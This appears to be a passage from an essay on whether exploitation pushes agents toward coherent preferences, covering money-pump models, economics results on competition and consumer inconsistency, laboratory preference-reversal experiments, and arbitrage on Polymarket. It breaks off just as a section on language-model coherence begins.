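Competitors can also harm an incoherent agent without exploiting it. Grace compares such an agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views of everything, trying to expand into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its main business the next. A steadier rival could take the company's customers by wasting less, without knowing why the company was so erratic.

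Grace writes, "We don't know how strong such forces are." AI Impacts says that, for all anyone knows, the push towards coherence could be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

### A cycle among ten goods

A small model gives a rough idea of how large these costs are. Suppose an agent's dinner is one of ten dishes. Three are the pizza slices from the money pump, which it ranks in a circle. It ranks five other dishes, in a fixed order, above any pizza, and the last two below. In each period, one of the other nine dishes comes up at random. Without looking ahead, the agent swaps if it prefers the new dish to its current one, and pays a small fee, e, for each swap.

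Say the agent starts with a slice of pizza. Of the nine dishes that might come up, five are better than any pizza, one is the slice it prefers to its own, and it would refuse the remaining three. So the next swap it accepts takes it out of the cycle with probability 5/6 and moves it round the cycle with probability 1/6. If x is the average number of swaps it makes within the cycle before leaving, then

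x = 1/6 × (1 + x), which gives x = 1/5.

These swaps cost the agent 0.2e on average, and it loses nothing more in the cycle because it never goes back to pizza once it has one of the five better dishes. The damage done by the cycle is less than 0.2e, since an agent with a consistent ranking of the three slices would also pay for some swaps among them on its way to a better dish. The agent returns to its original slice only if it makes three swaps within the cycle before it leaves, and the chance of that is 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 216.

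If an exploiter chooses which dish comes up, it offers only the next slice in the cycle, and the agent accepts every time and pays e every period without end. After a hundred periods the agent has paid 100e, which is 500 times the average loss to chance. It has also missed the five dishes it would have liked better. In the random version it would almost certainly have reached one of them within a few periods, and missing it could easily matter more to the agent than the fees.

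The result depends on the exploiter being the only source of offers. Suppose that after each of its offers a random dish also comes up, as before. The agent then leaves the cycle with probability 5/9 in each period, so on average it stays for 9/5 periods and the exploiter collects only 1.8e before losing it for good. The exploiter still knows the agent's preferences perfectly, but it can no longer keep better offers away.

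If the cycle is instead at the top of the ranking, so that the agent prefers the three slices to all seven other dishes, it eventually gets a slice and never goes back to the other dishes. From then on, the slice it wants next comes up with probability 1/9 each period, so it loses e/9 per period on average even if nobody tries to exploit it. An exploiter raises the loss to e per period, nine times as much.

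| Position of the cycle | What comes up each period | Cost of swaps within the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Below five better dishes | One random dish | 0.2e in total |
| Below five better dishes | The exploiter's offer, then one random dish | 1.8e to the exploiter, 0.2e to chance |
| Below five better dishes | Only the exploiter's offer | e per period, without end |
| Top of the ranking | One random dish | e/9 per period, without end |
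| Top of the ranking | Only the exploiter's offer | e per period, without end |

An adversary adds control of the menu. It makes sure that the next step round the cycle is always available, and if there is something better than the options in the cycle, it also has to keep that off the menu. How much this adds to the agent's losses depends on how often the next step would have come up anyway. With a hundred dishes and the cycle at the top, the agent would lose only e/99 per period by chance, and an exploiter would take ninety-nine times as much. If all the dishes were available in every period, the agent would pay e per period with or without an exploiter. The same is true of Omohundro's taxi passenger, who can always take a ride to any of the three cities. Robert's options are always open too, so his inconsistency leads to deaths even without an exploiter.

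The same pattern holds for beliefs, as with the rail traveller who bought both a train ticket and a coach seat. On average, an exploiter who set both fares would take about 600 times as much from her as she would lose in sure losses at random fares.

The model also suggests which inconsistencies would disappear without adversaries. A developer who trained agents on randomly chosen offers would hardly notice a one-off cost of 0.2e, but would eventually notice a steady loss of e/9 per period. Such training should therefore correct inconsistencies among the things an agent ends up with, but leave many of those among the things it holds only temporarily. The agent would look coherent until someone took control of which offers it received.

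Several simplifications make the exploiter look stronger than it would be in practice. The agent never learns or plans, though real agents sometimes do both. The exploiter knows the cycle from the start, but a real one would have to discover it, perhaps by making many offers that the agent refuses. A real exploiter would also have to keep the right goods in stock, and it might have better uses for its time.

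Other simplifications have the opposite effect. The fee is fixed at e, though an exploiter would raise it to the most the agent would pay. The random offers also model ordinary commerce poorly. The gym in Grace's example chose which offer to make next without knowing about cyclic preferences, and a business that keeps whatever sequence of offers earns the most money could end up money-pumping its customers without anyone having looked for an inconsistency.

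## Does competition among exploiters punish incoherent agents or protect them?

The exploiter in the ten-dish model did best when it controlled every offer the agent received. In most markets an exploiter has rivals who may know about the same weakness. Suppose several bookies learn that Alan will pay £0.60 for one ticket and £0.50 for the other, although the two together always pay £1. One bookie offers him both for £1.10. A rival can offer them for £1.08 and still be sure of a profit, so the bookies keep undercutting one another until the pair costs about £1. Alan then loses almost nothing, even though his credences still sum to 1.1.

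*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) makes the same point with apples. A woman who believes that eating an apple will save her life would pay $10 million for one, but shops sell apples to everybody at the same price, so her mistake is harmless. If she believes that only apples from Laibson's farm will save her, and Laibson knows it, her mistake will be very expensive. The sellers may be equally greedy in both cases, but in the second she won't buy from Laibson's competitors.

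### The theorem

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a general version of this. They define a "Dutch book" as any series of trades that leaves a consumer with strictly less than she started with, and they show that no consumer in a competitive market makes such a series of trades. The result holds even if consumers' tastes change from day to day and consumers are wrong about how they will behave in future.

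A familiar example is the person who wants to start a diet tomorrow, and tomorrow will want to start it the day after. Her preferences on any one day can satisfy all the axioms of expected-utility theory, so she is not incoherent in the strict sense. But her preferences today conflict with her preferences tomorrow, and an exploiter who trades with her on both days can pump her much as the department head pumped Mr. S.

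The protection comes from prices. If every good has one price at which anyone can buy or sell, whatever the consumer holds after a trade is worth as much as what she held before. She can't end up with less of everything, because that would be worth less. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, spell out the assumptions. The consumer knows current and future prices, and they don't change from one day to the next. Her preferences are time-separable, meaning she values a plan by adding up a separate value for each day's consumption. The main result also assumes that trading is free.

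### A consumer over three days

Laibson works through an example in which a consumer starts with 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. On day 1 she scores any plan as

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she consumes on each day. The logarithm means that each extra unit on a given day adds less than the one before. She gives the present double weight and treats days 2 and 3 alike. When day 2 arrives it becomes the present, and she scores what is left as

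ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

Her mistake is to expect, on day 1, that she will go on treating days 2 and 3 alike.

A lone arbitrageur, a trader who looks for riskless profits, can exploit this mistake. On day 1 he offers her (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) in exchange for (3, 2, 1). She values the two plans equally under her day-1 formula, so she is willing to swap, and he keeps about 0.17 units. On day 2 she holds 1.46 units for each remaining day and wants more of them immediately. He offers her 1.84 for day 2 and 0.92 for day 3, which she again values equally, and he keeps another 0.16. She ends with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), less than she started with on every day, though she never accepted a trade that looked bad to her.

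If arbitrageurs compete, they offer better terms until a unit on one day trades for a unit on any other. Suppose an incoherent agent starts with (3, 2, 1), her units on days 1, 2 and 3. On day 1 she swaps to (3, 1.5, 1.5), and on day 2 she swaps the remaining 1.5 and 1.5 for 2 and 1, which returns her to (3, 2, 1) with no loss.

| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Score if she refuses | Score if she accepts |
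|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone arbitrageur, day 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 1.445 | 1.445 |
| Lone arbitrageur, day 2 | 1.46, 1.46 | 1.84, 0.92 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Competition, day 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.445 | 1.504 |
| Competition, day 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 1 | 0.608 | 0.693 |

Competition has protected her and hidden her inconsistency without reducing it. Selden and Wei show that a consumer with logarithmic preferences like hers buys the same things as somebody whose tastes never change. In this case, that person would score plans on every day as ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃. At any prices, both would spend half of their wealth on day 1, a third on day 2 and a sixth on day 3.

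Competition undermines two arguments that, as Laibson explains, economists use to rule out inconsistent tastes. One is that money pumps would bankrupt inconsistent consumers, so such consumers can't matter much in the economy. The other is that money pumps are rare, so inconsistent tastes must be rare too. In a competitive market, inconsistent consumers could be common without anyone going bankrupt or any money pumps appearing.

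A consumer can also avoid the arbitrageur by predicting her own behavior correctly. Suppose she has the same tastes but knows that on day 2 she will rearrange whatever is left so that day 2 gets twice as much as day 3. She then judges an offer by the plan she will end up with, which always has the form (c₁, 2c, c). She values such a plan at least as highly as (3, 2, 1) only if c₁ × c is at least 3, and the plan with the smallest total that meets this condition is (3, 2, 1) itself. The arbitrageur would have to give her at least as much as she already has, so he could not profit.

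Self-knowledge matters more when trading has a cost. In an earlier paper, also called *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that transaction costs make Dutch books plausible, but only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. If each swap carries a small fee, the consumer in the example pays once to reach (3, 1.5, 1.5) and again to get back, and ends with (3, 2, 1) less two fees. If she foresaw this, she would not trade. The fees go to whoever runs the market, who doesn't need to know anything about her.

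### Losses that competition leaves in place

The theorem rules out ending up with less of everything, but a consumer can still end up with something all her selves like less than what she started with. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer has the same tastes but starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5) and ends with (3, 2, 1) in a competitive market. By her day-1 formula, what she started with scores 1.466 and what she ends with scores 1.445. Her day-2 and day-3 selves also prefer what she started with, because it leaves more for day 3 and the same amount for day 2.

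Here she may correctly predict that if she leaves 2 and 1.5 for later, her day-2 self will spend some of the day-3 share. She can't keep to her original plan, so she takes more on day 1. Nobody has profited, and the total is still 6 units. She could fix the problem by buying a contract on day 1 that binds her later selves. But Laibson notes that only a consumer who understands her own tastes would want one, that a third party might help her undo it, and that irreversible contracts are risky when people make mistakes.

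Whether the market has failed her is disputed. *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* argues that competitive markets give people with such preferences the greatest opportunity to get what they want, through voluntary exchanges between their different selves. This defends markets for the opportunity they provide, and it can hold even if every one of those selves wishes the trades hadn't happened.

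Without time-separable preferences, even the theorem's guarantee can fail. Selden and Wei recount a counterexample from Laibson and Yariv in which the consumer cares on day 1 only about what she will consume on day 3. On day 2 she ranks plans by ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α is between 0 and 1. The richer she is on day 2, the more she wants to spend immediately. Suppose α is ½ and a unit costs the same every day. If she reaches day 2 with one unit, she spends it all that day, but if she has half a unit, she saves it all for day 3. So if she starts with (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which is worth one unit, her best plan on day 1 is to throw half of it away. She then consumes (0, 0, 0.5), which is less on every day than she started with.

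The theorem also doesn't cover Mr. S., whose preferences form a cycle on a single day. Competition would still help him somewhat, because rival department heads would undercut the $25 fee until it only just covered the paperwork. But he would go on changing jobs and paying that lower fee each time.

### Prices that buyers don't notice

Competition protected Alan because he could see what each bookie charged and choose the cheapest. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, ask what happens when buyers overlook part of the price. They imagine a hotel, Hilton, whose rooms cost $100 each to supply. Guests don't consider parking or telephone charges when they book, but each later spends $20 on these extras, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Competition drives the advertised price of a room down to $80, so each guest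 pays $100 in total and Hilton breaks even.

A rival called Transparent then charges $100 for a room, makes its extras free and warns everybody about Hilton's charges. Guests heed the warning, but none of them move to Transparent. A guest who knows about the charges can avoid them, for instance by bringing a mobile phone, which takes about $10 worth of trouble. Hilton then costs her $90 including the trouble, and Transparent costs $100, so she stays at Hilton. Transparent has gained no customers and Hilton has lost $20 per guest, so neither has any reason to run the campaign. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

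The result depends on the share of guests who are unaware. When 80% are, the extras bring in an average of $16 per guest, so competition lowers the room price to $84. Unaware guests pay $104, while aware guests pay $94, counting the $10 of trouble it takes to avoid the extras. The extra $4 from each unaware guest subsidizes the aware guests, since the hotel only breaks even. If only 40% of guests are unaware, the room price is $92, and avoiding the extras brings the total to $102. Aware guests would then prefer Transparent, and the scheme collapses. In the model, hidden charges can survive, regardless of the number of hotels, when the unaware share exceeds the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, which here is $10/$20, or a half.

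Forgetting about parking charges doesn't necessarily break any axiom. But an agent with inconsistent preferences faces the same sellers, and a seller who can profit from forgetfulness can also profit from inconsistency by putting the costly step where the buyer doesn't look.

Buyers who notice the full price can still misjudge what they are buying. Laibson's slides describe a market where rival firms sell identical goods, and each buyer misjudges the value of each good at random, then picks the one that seems best. These errors make the goods look different, so every firm can charge more than its costs. If the errors follow a bell curve, raising the number of firms from ten to a million cuts this mark-up by only about two-thirds. In a textbook market without such errors, the mark-up would fall by a factor of 100,000. The mark-up is also proportional to the size of the errors, so sellers as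 a group gain when buyers are more confused.

### Monopoly after signing

Some economists and officials cite results like Laibson and Yariv's to argue that competition is the best consumer protection. In *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka call this the "safety-in-markets" argument and think it greatly overstates the benefits of competition. One of their counterexamples comes from an earlier paper by Heidhues and Köszegi, *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*.

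A borrower takes a loan and repays it in two later instalments. Paying an instalment of size x causes her x²/2 in hardship, so two small payments hurt less than one large one. When she signs, she gives both instalments full weight, but when the first falls due she will give the second only half weight. If she knows this, competing lenders offer her 2 units, which she must repay in two instalments of 1, with no option to postpone. The loan is worth 2 − ½ − ½ = 1 to her when she signs.

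If she underestimates her own impatience, even slightly, the lenders do better with another contract. They offer her 3 units and two ways to repay. She can make a single early payment of about 1.73, as she expects to, or pay 1 now and 2 later. When the time comes, the early payment would cost her 1.5, and the instalments also seem to cost 1.5 because she counts the later one at half, so the smallest inducement makes her postpone. She had expected the loan to be worth 1.5 to her, but by the standards she had when she signed, it is worth 3 − ½ − 2 = ½.

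The lender lent 3 units and got 3 back, so it makes no profit from the borrower. Competition forced lenders to offer whichever loan looked best on the day of signing, and that loan included a repayment plan that nobody would use. The consumer in Laibson's example could return to the market each day and trade at the going price, but this borrower can deal only with her lender once she has signed, so the competition ends before her inconsistency appears.

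An exploiter therefore needs, besides hostility and knowledge of the victim's weakness, either market power, if only at the moment the victim chooses, or terms that the victim doesn't compare with anyone else's. Alan's bookies had neither, but the arbitrageur who faced no rivals had enough market power.

Heidhues and colleagues also describe markets in which sellers keep their profits despite competition. They report that German banks earned about €2,560 a year per customer from securities transactions. Even if an account cost €1,500 to run and the customer left after a year, a bank that competed away its whole profit would have to pay each new customer more than €1,000. But people with no interest in the account would then open one just for the money. If claiming the payment takes €100 worth of trouble, a bank can't offer much more than €100 without attracting these opportunists, so it keeps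 about €960 on every genuine customer. As long as there are enough opportunists to make a larger payment a loss, banks can't compete by returning this profit to their ordinary customers.

### Exploiters as a product of the market

The missing-bookie objection takes the number of exploiters as given. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* that markets produce them. If people have a weakness that yields more than the usual profit, they write, "someone will take advantage of it" (quoted by ProMarket). Akerlof explained in an interview with the IMF (2015) that some business people deciding where to invest will look for unusual profits from other people's weaknesses and invest where they find them. He and Shiller call the result a "phishing equilibrium".

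This seems to contradict Laibson and Yariv, who also assume that traders go where the profit is. But more traders help the victim only if they compete over the thing that is hurting her. More bookies would make Alan's tickets cheaper, whereas more hotels would lower the advertised price of a room but not the parking charges.

Competition also affects whether anyone looks for a weakness. Suppose that discovering Alan's credences costs £5 in research, and that rivals can see the first bookie's offers and copy them. The price of the pair soon falls to £1 and the first bookie never recovers his £5, so he has no reason to do the research. Weaknesses may therefore go unexploited when rivals can see and copy how to exploit them, and a would-be exploiter does better with a weakness it can keep secret.

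Two models by the economist Ran Spiegler and colleagues show how markets can exploit people's mistakes. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies people who decide whether to buy a lottery ticket by asking one previous buyer how it went. A lottery that pays £1 nine times in ten and loses £20 otherwise has an average loss of £1.10, but nine in ten of these people will hear a good report and buy. The paper shows that a market can exploit them even without a swindler selling tickets, through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. In Spiegler's earlier model of "quacks", which Heidhues and colleagues summarise, consumers choose among worthless services based on a few recent results, and the sellers make positive profits. Szech (2011) analysed a related market in which buyers rely on word of mouth to judge quality, and found that in one equilibrium the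 combined gains of consumers and firms fall towards zero as the number of firms grows.

A review from the Independent Institute objects to Akerlof and Shiller's sweeping claims of omnipresent phishing, and notes that their book later retreats from some of them. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theoretic analysis, finds that an honest trader can sometimes have the advantage. Heidhues and colleagues similarly find that a firm gains by exposing its competitors' hidden fees if the product is worth more than it costs and there are enough competitors. If the product is worth less than it costs, no firm exposes the fees, however many firms there are, because a buyer who understood the full price would not buy from anyone.

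### Keeping the victim incoherent

Grace's account of how losses might lead to coherence requires somebody to notice the losses, but an exploiter usually benefits when they go unnoticed. Laibson calls this problem the "curse of education", because teaching a customer makes her less profitable. If she learns that tap water is as good as bottled water, she will pay less for the bottle. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, and they point out that manufacturers go to some trouble to hide that cost.

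An exploiter as crude as the department head may help the victim notice the inconsistency, but a seller who hides the terms makes it harder to notice than if there were no adversary. Exploiters also have a commercial reason to take the victim's money slowly, since they can get nothing more from a bankrupt victim.

Customers learn from the fees they pay. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that the extra fees people pay their banks fall the longer they have been customers. But they expect hidden charges to last, because new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges. Learning also tends to be specific to one fee. Heidhues and colleagues add that firms have strong incentives to devise new unexpected charges, even when rivals can copy them, and no such incentive to devise terms that would help their customers.

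Outsiders such as consumer magazines can do some of the teaching instead. Gabaix and Laibson doubt they can do enough, since non-profit advisers often lack money and commercial ones may prefer to give bad advice. Personal-finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend that readers actively manage their investments, which gives readers a reason to buy the next issue.

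## What has happened when inconsistent choices and prices were exploited for real?

Economists who run money pumps in the laboratory want people to notice their inconsistencies, whereas a seller who profits from a customer's inconsistency would rather she didn't. The economists charge people for their inconsistencies within minutes and then ask similar questions again, which gives exploitation a very good chance of making people coherent.

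### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Most of these experiments use an inconsistency called preference reversal. A participant is offered two gambles. The safe bet gives her 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance of losing $1. The long shot gives her 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 of losing $1.50. On average the two are worth almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people pick the safe bet when choosing between them but name a higher selling price for the long shot. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971 and later found it among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino, according to the review *Preference Reversal* (Braga 2003).

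Someone who picks a safe bet over a long shot, but prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3, seems to have circular preferences. She should prefer the long shot to $4, $4 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. To test this, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Among the reversals where the sum fell between a person's two prices, only 10% involved circular choices. In almost two-thirds, the person chose the money over either bet, although she had priced the long shot above it. So the problem is usually that her price for the long shot doesn't fit her own choices. She is still incoherent, since no single ranking fits all her answers, and an exploiter who can hold her to both her choices and her prices can profit.

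Without an exploiter, a reversal costs very little. The economist Glenn Harrison estimated from one experiment's data that an inconsistent answer cost a participant about 12 cents if the experimenter played that answer for real. Braga thinks this estimate is too low because nobody can observe what a bet is worth to a person. Braga gives an example where the real cost would be four times the measured one.

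### Pumping the participants

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran a money pump in 1985. Their participants chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of six pairs, priced all twelve bets, then repeated the whole procedure. In one version, the experimenter warned them that he could carry out any trade their answers implied they would accept. After each run, he did this once for every pair in which they had chosen one bet but put a higher price on the other. For example, if a participant had chosen the safe bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5, he sold her the long shot for $5, swapped it for the safe bet, and bought the safe bet back for $3. She ended up with neither bet and had lost $2 of her $7 stake.

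| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average size of a reversal, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

The pump took an average of $3.27 per reversal in the first run, about 27 times Harrison's estimate of 12 cents, and still about seven times as much if the true cost is four times his estimate. The warning alone didn't reduce reversals, since the group that heard it reversed more often in the first run than the group that didn't. Losing money seems to have helped, since reversals fell by a third in the pumped group and by about a tenth in the other. But the pumped group started with more reversals and the two groups ended with almost the same number, so chance may explain part of the difference.

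Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) used a harsher design. They showed each participant one pair of bets at a time and ran a money pump on anyone who reversed, repeating it on the same pair until the person's answers agreed. Of 83 people, 29 reversed on the first pair, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of losses. Sixteen people reversed on the second pair and seven on the third. Of the 40 people who had lost money to the pump before the third pair, only one reversed on it, compared with six of the 43 who had never lost any. The comparison is more impressive because the people who had lost money were the ones who had been prone to reversing.

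Braga points out that Chu and Chu never played any of the bets, so the participants had no reason to care which bet they preferred. They only had to keep their stated prices in line with their stated choices. Chu and Chu were also still exploiting inconsistencies on each new pair of bets, so the experiment shows that people learn to protect themselves while an exploiter is present, but not what they do after the exploiter is gone.

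### Choices that nobody was exploiting

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, exposed people to a money pump in one setting and tested whether the correction carried over to another, where nobody could profit from a reversal. It did, even when the choices in the second setting were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People stopped reversing mainly by lowering the prices they put on long shots, and Tversky and colleagues had attributed most reversals to overpricing of these bets.

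This is the closest direct test of the view that incoherence is punished only where somebody exploits it, and the result fits that view poorly. Participants who lost money to an exploiter in one setting became more consistent in another. If people generally learn this way, the pressure towards coherence depends on whether an agent has ever met an exploiter, and a few exploiters could make people more consistent in many choices that nobody exploits.

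A 2007 follow-up by Cherry and Shogren further weakens the link to exploiters. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that the same effects appeared when the experimenters taught participants about money pumps with made-up examples and took no money from them. Someone still had to point out the inconsistency, however.

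The experiments tested the carry-over soon after the lesson, so they don't show how long it lasts. It also isn't clear what people learned. Cherry and Shogren found that pumping lowered the prices people later put on other low-probability gambles that weren't part of a pair. A participant might have learned to compare her prices with her choices, or she might just have learned that long shots are worth less than they look. That second lesson would remove this particular reversal but leave the rest of her preferences as incoherent as before.

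### Repetition without a pump

People might also become consistent by practising in a market where no one exploits them. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had participants sell each bet in an auction five times in a row. In the auctions for real money, 55 out of 100 choices conflicted with the prices people asked in the first auction, and 34 with the prices they asked in the fifth.

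Loomes and colleagues suspected that part of this fall was an artefact. In some of these auctions the seller with the lowest asking price received the second-lowest price, so the announced price was always near the bottom of what people had asked. If people drift towards the prices they see, their asking prices fall, and prices for long shots can fall furthest. Loomes and colleagues therefore set the price at the middle of the group's bids and ran each auction six times with 175 people. When they compared selling prices with choices, 59 people reversed in the first round and 61 in the last. With buying prices, the number rose from 49 to 53.

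The same auctions did shrink a different anomaly, people's tendency to ask more for a bet they own than they would pay for it. Someone who asks too much learns straight away that she has failed to sell at a price she would have welcomed. The money pumps compared a person's price for the long shot with her later choice between the two bets, but the auctions did not. That may be why the reversals survived. This fits the view that some inconsistencies go uncorrected unless somebody puts the conflicting responses together, though that could be a teacher rather than an adversary.

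Loomes and colleagues doubt that the money-pump experiments can teach us much about ordinary life. Outside the laboratory, people encounter transparent money pumps mostly in confidence tricks, and they protect themselves with simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited e-mail offers.

### What an arbitrageur could take from shoppers

The economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed a way in 2011 to measure the same vulnerability in real shopping. Their money pump index starts from the idea that if a shopper buys one basket when she could have had another for less, she prefers the one she bought. Here is an invented shopper who contradicts herself:

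| | Price of bread | Price of milk | What she buys | What it costs | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2 | £1 | 3 bread, 1 milk | £7 | £5 |
| Week 2 | £1 | £2 | 1 bread, 3 milk | £7 | £5 |

In week 1 she spends £7 on the bready basket although she could have had the milky one for £5, so she seems to prefer the bready one. In week 2 her purchases imply the opposite. If the prices kept alternating, an arbitrageur could buy the basket she doesn't buy each week for £5, store it, and sell it to her the following week for the £7 she was about to spend on the same goods. He would make £4 every two weeks, out of the £14 she spends. The index is the amount he could make divided by her total spending, here 4/14, or about 29%.

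When Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the index to records of households' food purchases, they found many contradictions, but an arbitrageur could have taken only small amounts. To take them, he would have needed each household's purchase history, somewhere to store the groceries and some assurance that the old prices would return. A household whose tastes had changed between the two weeks would also wrongly look inconsistent. Like the Dutch books that Andrews and Sarkar computed against language models, the index measures vulnerability, and in both cases the actual loss was zero.

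### Prices that don't add up on Polymarket

Exploiters are much easier to find where prices are public and a program can do the trading. Polymarket is a prediction market where people trade shares in future events. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, a "No" share pays $1 if it doesn't, and traders read the price as a probability. When a question has several possible answers and exactly one will be true, the Yes prices should add up to $1.

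Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, studied the markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025 and looked for traders who had profited when the prices didn't add up. They distinguish arbitrage within one market, which they call rebalancing, from arbitrage that combines two markets about the same event. The prices in this table are invented:

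| Kind | What the arbitrageur buys | Cost | Certain payout | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing, Yes side | Yes on candidates A ($0.45), B ($0.35) and C ($0.12) | $0.92 | $1 | $0.08 |
| Rebalancing, No side | No on A ($0.50), B ($0.60) and C ($0.84) | $1.94 | $2 | $0.06 |
| Combinatorial | "Democrat wins" ($0.48) in one market; "Republican by under 5 points" ($0.30) and "Republican by 5 or more" ($0.16) in another | $0.94 | $1 | $0.06 |

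Two of the three candidates must lose, so two of the three No shares pay out. In the combinatorial case, each market can be consistent by itself, but one puts the Republican's chances at 52% and the other at 46%, and the arbitrageur profits from the difference.

Saguillo and colleagues estimate the total taken at about $39.6 million. Roughly $29 million came from rebalancing among several outcomes, and $10.6 million from the simplest case, in which the Yes and No prices of a single outcome don't add up to $1. Arbitrage across markets brought in less than $100,000. To find it, someone has to work out that two differently worded questions depend on each other, and Saguillo and colleagues had to use a language model and then check its suggestions by hand. The ten most successful accounts collected about $8.2 million. The top one made $2 million in 4,049 transactions, and the largest accounts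 trade so often that they are probably automated.

The total is probably too high, or at least includes more than riskless profit, because Saguillo and colleagues treated trades by one account within about an hour as parts of one arbitrage. Someone who buys Yes at $0.40 and, after the price moves, buys No at $0.50 has locked in ten cents, but she was betting until she bought No. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted only cases where a trader assembled a full set of shares within ten minutes, or bought shares and converted them with a Polymarket tool within about ten seconds. They found $291,424 for the same year. They also left out the single-outcome case, because Polymarket shows Yes and No as two views of one list of orders. When they replayed a week of data in May 2026, more than 308 million messages, they found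 only 20 mismatches between the two views, all of which looked like glitches in the data feed.

The two figures measure different things. The $40 million is best read as an upper estimate of what people earned by trading around inconsistent prices, and exploiters may have earned only a small fraction of it without risk.

### How quickly the gaps close

Gebele and colleagues also measured how long the gaps lasted, using order records from sampled hours in April and May 2026. Among gaps that opened and closed within the hour, the median lasted 16 seconds when the Yes shares were too cheap and 8 seconds when the No shares were. There were 253 of the first kind and only five of the second, so comparing the two times means little. More than half of all the gaps, 366 of 624, were open at both the start and the end of the hour.

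The conversion tool probably explains much of this. A trader who buys a cheap set of No shares can turn it into cash at once and reuse the money, but one who buys a cheap set of Yes shares has to hold it until the event is over. If the set costs $0.98 and the election is ten months away, he earns two cents for the wait and might do better with a savings account. So inconsistent prices can persist even when automated exploiters can see them, as long as collecting the profit is slow.

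Where traders can collect the profit quickly, it has shrunk. The median profit on a conversion was about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026. Gebele and colleagues read this as a sign of growing competition, though they acknowledge that the mix of markets also changed.

### Bots on public blockchains

Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that computers update in batches called blocks. On many blockchains, pending trades are publicly visible before they enter a block, and bots watch them for chances to profit. Saguillo and colleagues describe the general practice, known as maximal extractable value, as making money by inserting, reordering or leaving out transactions within a block, often at the expense of ordinary users.

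Some of this is plain arbitrage. If one exchange sells a token for $100 and another buys it for $101, a bot can put both trades into a single transaction that either goes through completely or not at all, so it takes no risk. On Polymarket, by contrast, one of the two trades can go through while the other fails. Bots also profit from trades they can see coming. Suppose a user submits an order to buy a token at $100 and will accept any price up to $101. A bot buys first and pushes the price up, the user's order goes through at close to $101, and the bot sells. Even if the user's preferences are coherent, she loses money because the bot can see her order and the highest price she will accept.

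Saguillo and colleagues note that most people in the field think arbitrage does more good than harm because it brings prices into line, though they still argue about whether the bots keep too much of the gain.

### Who lost the money?

Inconsistent prices can come from traders who are each coherent. In the case of the three candidates whose Yes shares cost $0.92 together, one person sold A at $0.45 because he thought A's chances were 40%, another sold B at $0.35 and thought that was generous, and a third sold C at $0.12. Together they received $0.92 and will have to pay out $1, though two of them will make money. Each may be as coherent as Mahtani's gambler Betty, with no inconsistency to notice or correct. Christensen's husband and wife, who disagree about the rain, are likewise open to a Dutch book only as a couple.

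A market can also produce consistent prices while many of the people in it remain inconsistent. In the sixth round of the auctions that Loomes and colleagues ran, individual participants still asked significantly more for a bet than they would pay for it, but the market prices, which depend only on the median participant, no longer showed a significant gap.

Some traders who lost money on Polymarket made mistakes of their own. One account bought both Yes and No shares in the same outcome for less than two cents each and made $58,983 on a single trade. Whoever sold at those prices had probably slipped or was running a faulty program. Such errors differ from cyclic preferences, though, and there is no evidence on whether the sellers learned from them.

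The people who lost in the laboratory changed their choices, usually within a round or two. They had little alternative, because the experimenter held them to their answers and soon offered them another pair of bets. Polymarket's traders can leave whenever they like, and new ones can replace them. We can't tell from the shrinking profits there whether the losers changed, left or were replaced, because competition between bots chasing the same price gaps would shrink the profits even if the same people kept making the same trades. Saguillo and colleagues and Gebele and colleagues both traced the winning accounts. Because the ledger is public, someone could also trace the losing accounts to see whether they stopped selling shares too cheaply or stopped trading altogether.

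## How incoherent are language models, and did they need exploiters to become less so?

Experimenters made people more consistent by taking their money. Developers have trained many generations of language models without anyone profiting from the inconsistencies in the models' answers. If the models have become more coherent anyway, exploitation can't be the only cause of coherence.

### The best bet against a forecast

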